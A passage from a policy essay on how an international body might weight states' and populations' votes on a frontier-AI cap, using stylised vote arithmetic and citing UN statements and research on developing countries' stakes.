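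Uruguay had described the possible losses two months earlier in New York, in another *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The group feared that developing countries would remain "mere consumers" of AI, and that systems trained on a few languages would erode cultural diversity. It also objected to restrictions on the flow of technology and to the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation.

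Most of these hopes and fears concern AI in general, so a body can't simply count them as stakes in a cap. Other concerns could count in favour of a cap. Tammsaar also told UN News that developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. A cap would give them time, unless developer states combined it with restrictions on selling chips and models. Pakistan's government seems to have had both possibilities in mind. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the government supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

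Few governments have quantified any of this. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw states' views converging: AI's promise for development, unequal capacity, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None of these concerns a limit on frontier AI, so a body that wanted to know developing members' stakes in a cap would have to ask them about the cap itself.

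It would also have to ask them separately. The Group of 77 speaks jointly with China, which is a developer state, so its statements leave out matters on which China and the rest of the group disagree. Developing countries differ from one another too. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, divide them into four types:

- most members of the African Union, which put development first
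- the countries of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which balance outside rules against one another
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want their own technology and a part in shaping the rules
- Pacific and Caribbean island states, which rely largely on regional organisations and the UN

Differences in capacity explain much of this. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6 per cent of the number in the United States.

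Regional priorities also suggest different stakes in a cap. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, analysed 327 documents on AI from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. All four prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and climate, but the African Union emphasised agriculture and ASEAN emphasised cybersecurity. A country that mainly wants advice for farmers may lose little under a cap, since existing models can provide it, while one worried about cyberattacks may have more to lose without a cap. The documents date from 2015 to 2024, so they are better evidence of long-standing priorities than of views on the latest models.

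These differences can change the result. Suppose a third of the 3 billion people in developing members would gain three units each without a cap and the rest would gain nothing, so the average gain is still one unit. At a risk of 2 per cent, 1 billion of them would be one unit better off without a cap, and 2 billion would be two units worse off. If each side casts its own votes, "no cap" still wins narrowly, by 7.25 billion to 7.025 billion. If one delegate casts all 5 billion of the group's votes for the cap, the cap wins by 8.025 billion to 6.25 billion. Cai and Guan think a single bloc of developing countries is unlikely in the near term and expect looser cooperation on particular issues. Separate delegations would also give a more accurate count.

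Developer states could try to win over developing members by sharing the benefits. If "no cap" came with guaranteed access to the best models, so that each person in developing members gained 2.5 units instead of one, those members would change sides and "no cap" would win with 72 per cent of the votes. The body would have to check that the access was real. The South Centre notes that the UN secretary-general has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. In this model, that is one dollar for each person in developing members, which could hardly be worth the extra 1.5 units.

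### What excluded states lose

At a risk of 2 per cent, excluded states have only 5 per cent of the votes on the cap, because each person's gain of 1.5 units and loss of 2 units nearly cancel. Their main concern is who may build. Suppose the cap is in place, developer states may build above it with permission, and the body votes on whether excluded states may do the same.

If excluded states built frontier AI, each of their people would gain five units from the new industry. Each person in developer states would lose one unit to competition, while each person in developing members would gain half a unit from lower prices. Having more developers would also add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, a loss of one unit for everyone. Each person in excluded states would therefore be four units better off, which gives those states 5 billion votes in favour. Everyone else would be worse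 off and would have 7.2 billion votes against. Excluded states would lose the vote, but they would have 41 per cent of the votes instead of 5 per cent, more than any other group.

States without frontier AI might never manage to build it, even with permission. The table shows how the votes divide if the body uses these states' real chance of success, their chance if developer states stopped obstructing them, or an equal right to build, with success assumed to be certain.

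| Baseline for excluded states | Baseline for everyone else | Votes to let them build | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of building | 2% chance | 100 million | 144 million |
| 10% chance, without obstruction | 10% chance | 500 million | 720 million |
| Equal right to build | Equal right | 5 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 10% chance, without obstruction | 2% chance | 500 million | 144 million |
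| Equal right to build | 2% chance | 5 billion | 144 million |

If the body uses the same baseline for everyone, the baseline doesn't affect the result. If excluded states are less likely to build, their gain shrinks, and other people's losses from competition and accidents shrink by the same proportion. Excluded states win only if the body measures their loss against what they could have built and everyone else's against what will probably happen. A government may have good reasons to demand an equal right to build, but it should then accept that other countries' fears count as if it were going to build.

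Being barred from building can harm even a state that would never have built anything. A treaty that lets some countries build and forbids others could damage the interest in recognition that Brighouse and Fleurbaey include in a person's stake. The Group of 77 has expressed this kind of interest in practical terms. In its July statement, it predicted that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology", including the ability to develop and govern it. In its May statement, it rejected any approach that excludes most of the world's population.

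Suppose each person in the excluded states loses a tenth of a unit in standing and bargaining power under the ban. That adds 125 million votes for letting those states build. If they have a 2 per cent chance of building, they win by 225 million votes to 144 million. At 10 per cent, they lose by 720 million to 625 million. So their case is strongest when they are least likely to build, because the ban then prevents little danger but still lowers their status.

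Which states belong in this group depends on the treaty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes chips, computing power and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China, so a treaty that let only existing developers build would exclude nearly everyone else. That would change little for most countries, but it would matter much more to India, which wants its own technology and has more people than this group combined. The body should therefore estimate each country's stakes before it decides which ones to bar. If it barred them first, it could treat their lack of an AI industry as proof that they had little to lose.

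### Who votes for populations that bear only risk

Some of these people have a state of their own that could vote for them. In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Mohamed Shareef of the firm Nexia Maldives argues that small island states face the same AI risks as larger countries, but with less institutional capacity, smaller markets and greater dependence on suppliers. Their governments could cast the votes but might struggle to check the estimates that determine how many they get. Bąk and colleagues report a similar problem in their own region, where policymakers are trying to keep pace with foreign AI and have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. Bąk and colleagues want the Global Dialogue to set up a permanent group, with members from every region, that could commission independent assessments.

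In the model, such a group could affect the result, because "no cap" wins at a risk of 2 per cent and the cap wins at 2.1 per cent. If small states have to rely on the developers for the risk estimate, the developers can decide the result through the estimate they supply, without voting themselves.

Other people who bear only risk live in states that gain. They might be in a poor region of a developer state, with an old power grid and no money for AI services. The body would first have to identify them, which it can't do from national averages. A household survey could show who doesn't use AI, though some of those people would still benefit from new medicines or better public services.

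Suppose half a billion of the 1.2 billion people live in developer states and other rich members, and the risk is 2.1 per cent. Those half a billion people have 1.05 billion votes, all for the cap. The table shows what happens to those votes under three arrangements.

| Who casts these people's votes | Votes for no cap | Votes for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| They cast their own | 5.975 billion | 6.57 billion |
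| Their governments add them to the national vote | 7.025 billion | 5.52 billion |
| Their governments subtract them from the national vote | 4.925 billion | 5.52 billion |

Adding these people's votes to the national total reverses the result, as with country A's displaced workers. Subtracting the votes gives the correct result but leaves these people without a say.

Most of these people are competent adults who don't need trustees, so they should have their own ballot, or at least elect their own delegates.

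In a national referendum with equal votes, the rest of the country would outvote the exposed region every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule does not give members of persistent minorities equal power, and that the usual view of power leaves out the advantage of being numerous. On this argument, institutions that limit a national majority, such as federalism, need not be undemocratic. That supports giving the region separate delegates, even if most of the country objects.

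People scattered across dozens of countries would still find it hard to campaign. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that a group above a certain size gets more media attention and gathers momentum, which gives its members more influence than their votes alone. They consider this an illegitimate source of unequal power, but doubt that anyone could prevent it entirely without harming freedom of association. They mention Christiano's proposal to give every option an equal voice in the debate as one remedy. An AI body could pay for a campaign for each option, regardless of how many supporters it has or how wealthy they are.

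The campaigns would have to start early, while the options are still being drafted. Bąk and colleagues object to treating people whom AI harms as "stakeholders" to consult after others have drafted the options. By the time the body asks whether to have a cap, the drafters may already have left out the option these people most need, such as a cap that stays in place until their power grid is safe.

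### Checks for a finished scheme

Someone judging a proposed division of votes could begin with these checks, most of which need only the scheme's own figures:

- Find the value of each disputed estimate at which the result changes. If credible estimates fall on both sides of it, the treaty needs a rule for close votes.
- Compare each group's share of the votes with its share of people and of states, and ask for a reason wherever they differ widely. Excluded states have 15 per cent of the people and 5 per cent of the votes on the cap because their gains and losses nearly cancel. Their lack of AI companies would not be an acceptable reason.
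- Calculate who can change the result. On some blockchains, people vote in proportion to the money they have put in, and Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Swimming with Whales*, note that a few large holders can control every decision without owning everything. In the model, suppose the risk is 2 per cent and each group votes as a block. The other four groups can vote in 16 ways. Developer states change the result in 12 of them, while other rich members, developing members and populations bearing only risk each do so in four. Excluded states never do. Other rich members therefore have as much power with 8 per cent of the votes as developing members have with 24 per cent.
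- Apply the scheme to a different question. If it fixes the shares permanently, excluded states will have 5 per cent of the votes on who may build, although their stakes would justify 41 per cent.
- Look for anyone whose votes another person could cast against them, especially people who bear only risk in states that gain.
- Check that the body uses the same baseline and the same probabilities for every group.
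- Ask what happens to people who have nothing to gain and lose the vote. If a catastrophe could kill them, a promise of compensation isn't enough, and the scheme needs a maximum risk that no weighted majority can exceed.
- Find out which members can test a model themselves. Cai and Guan argue that it is easy to put developing countries on a list of signatories, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models and use computing power. A member that can't do so has to trust a developer's estimate of the danger, which also determines how many votes that member gets.
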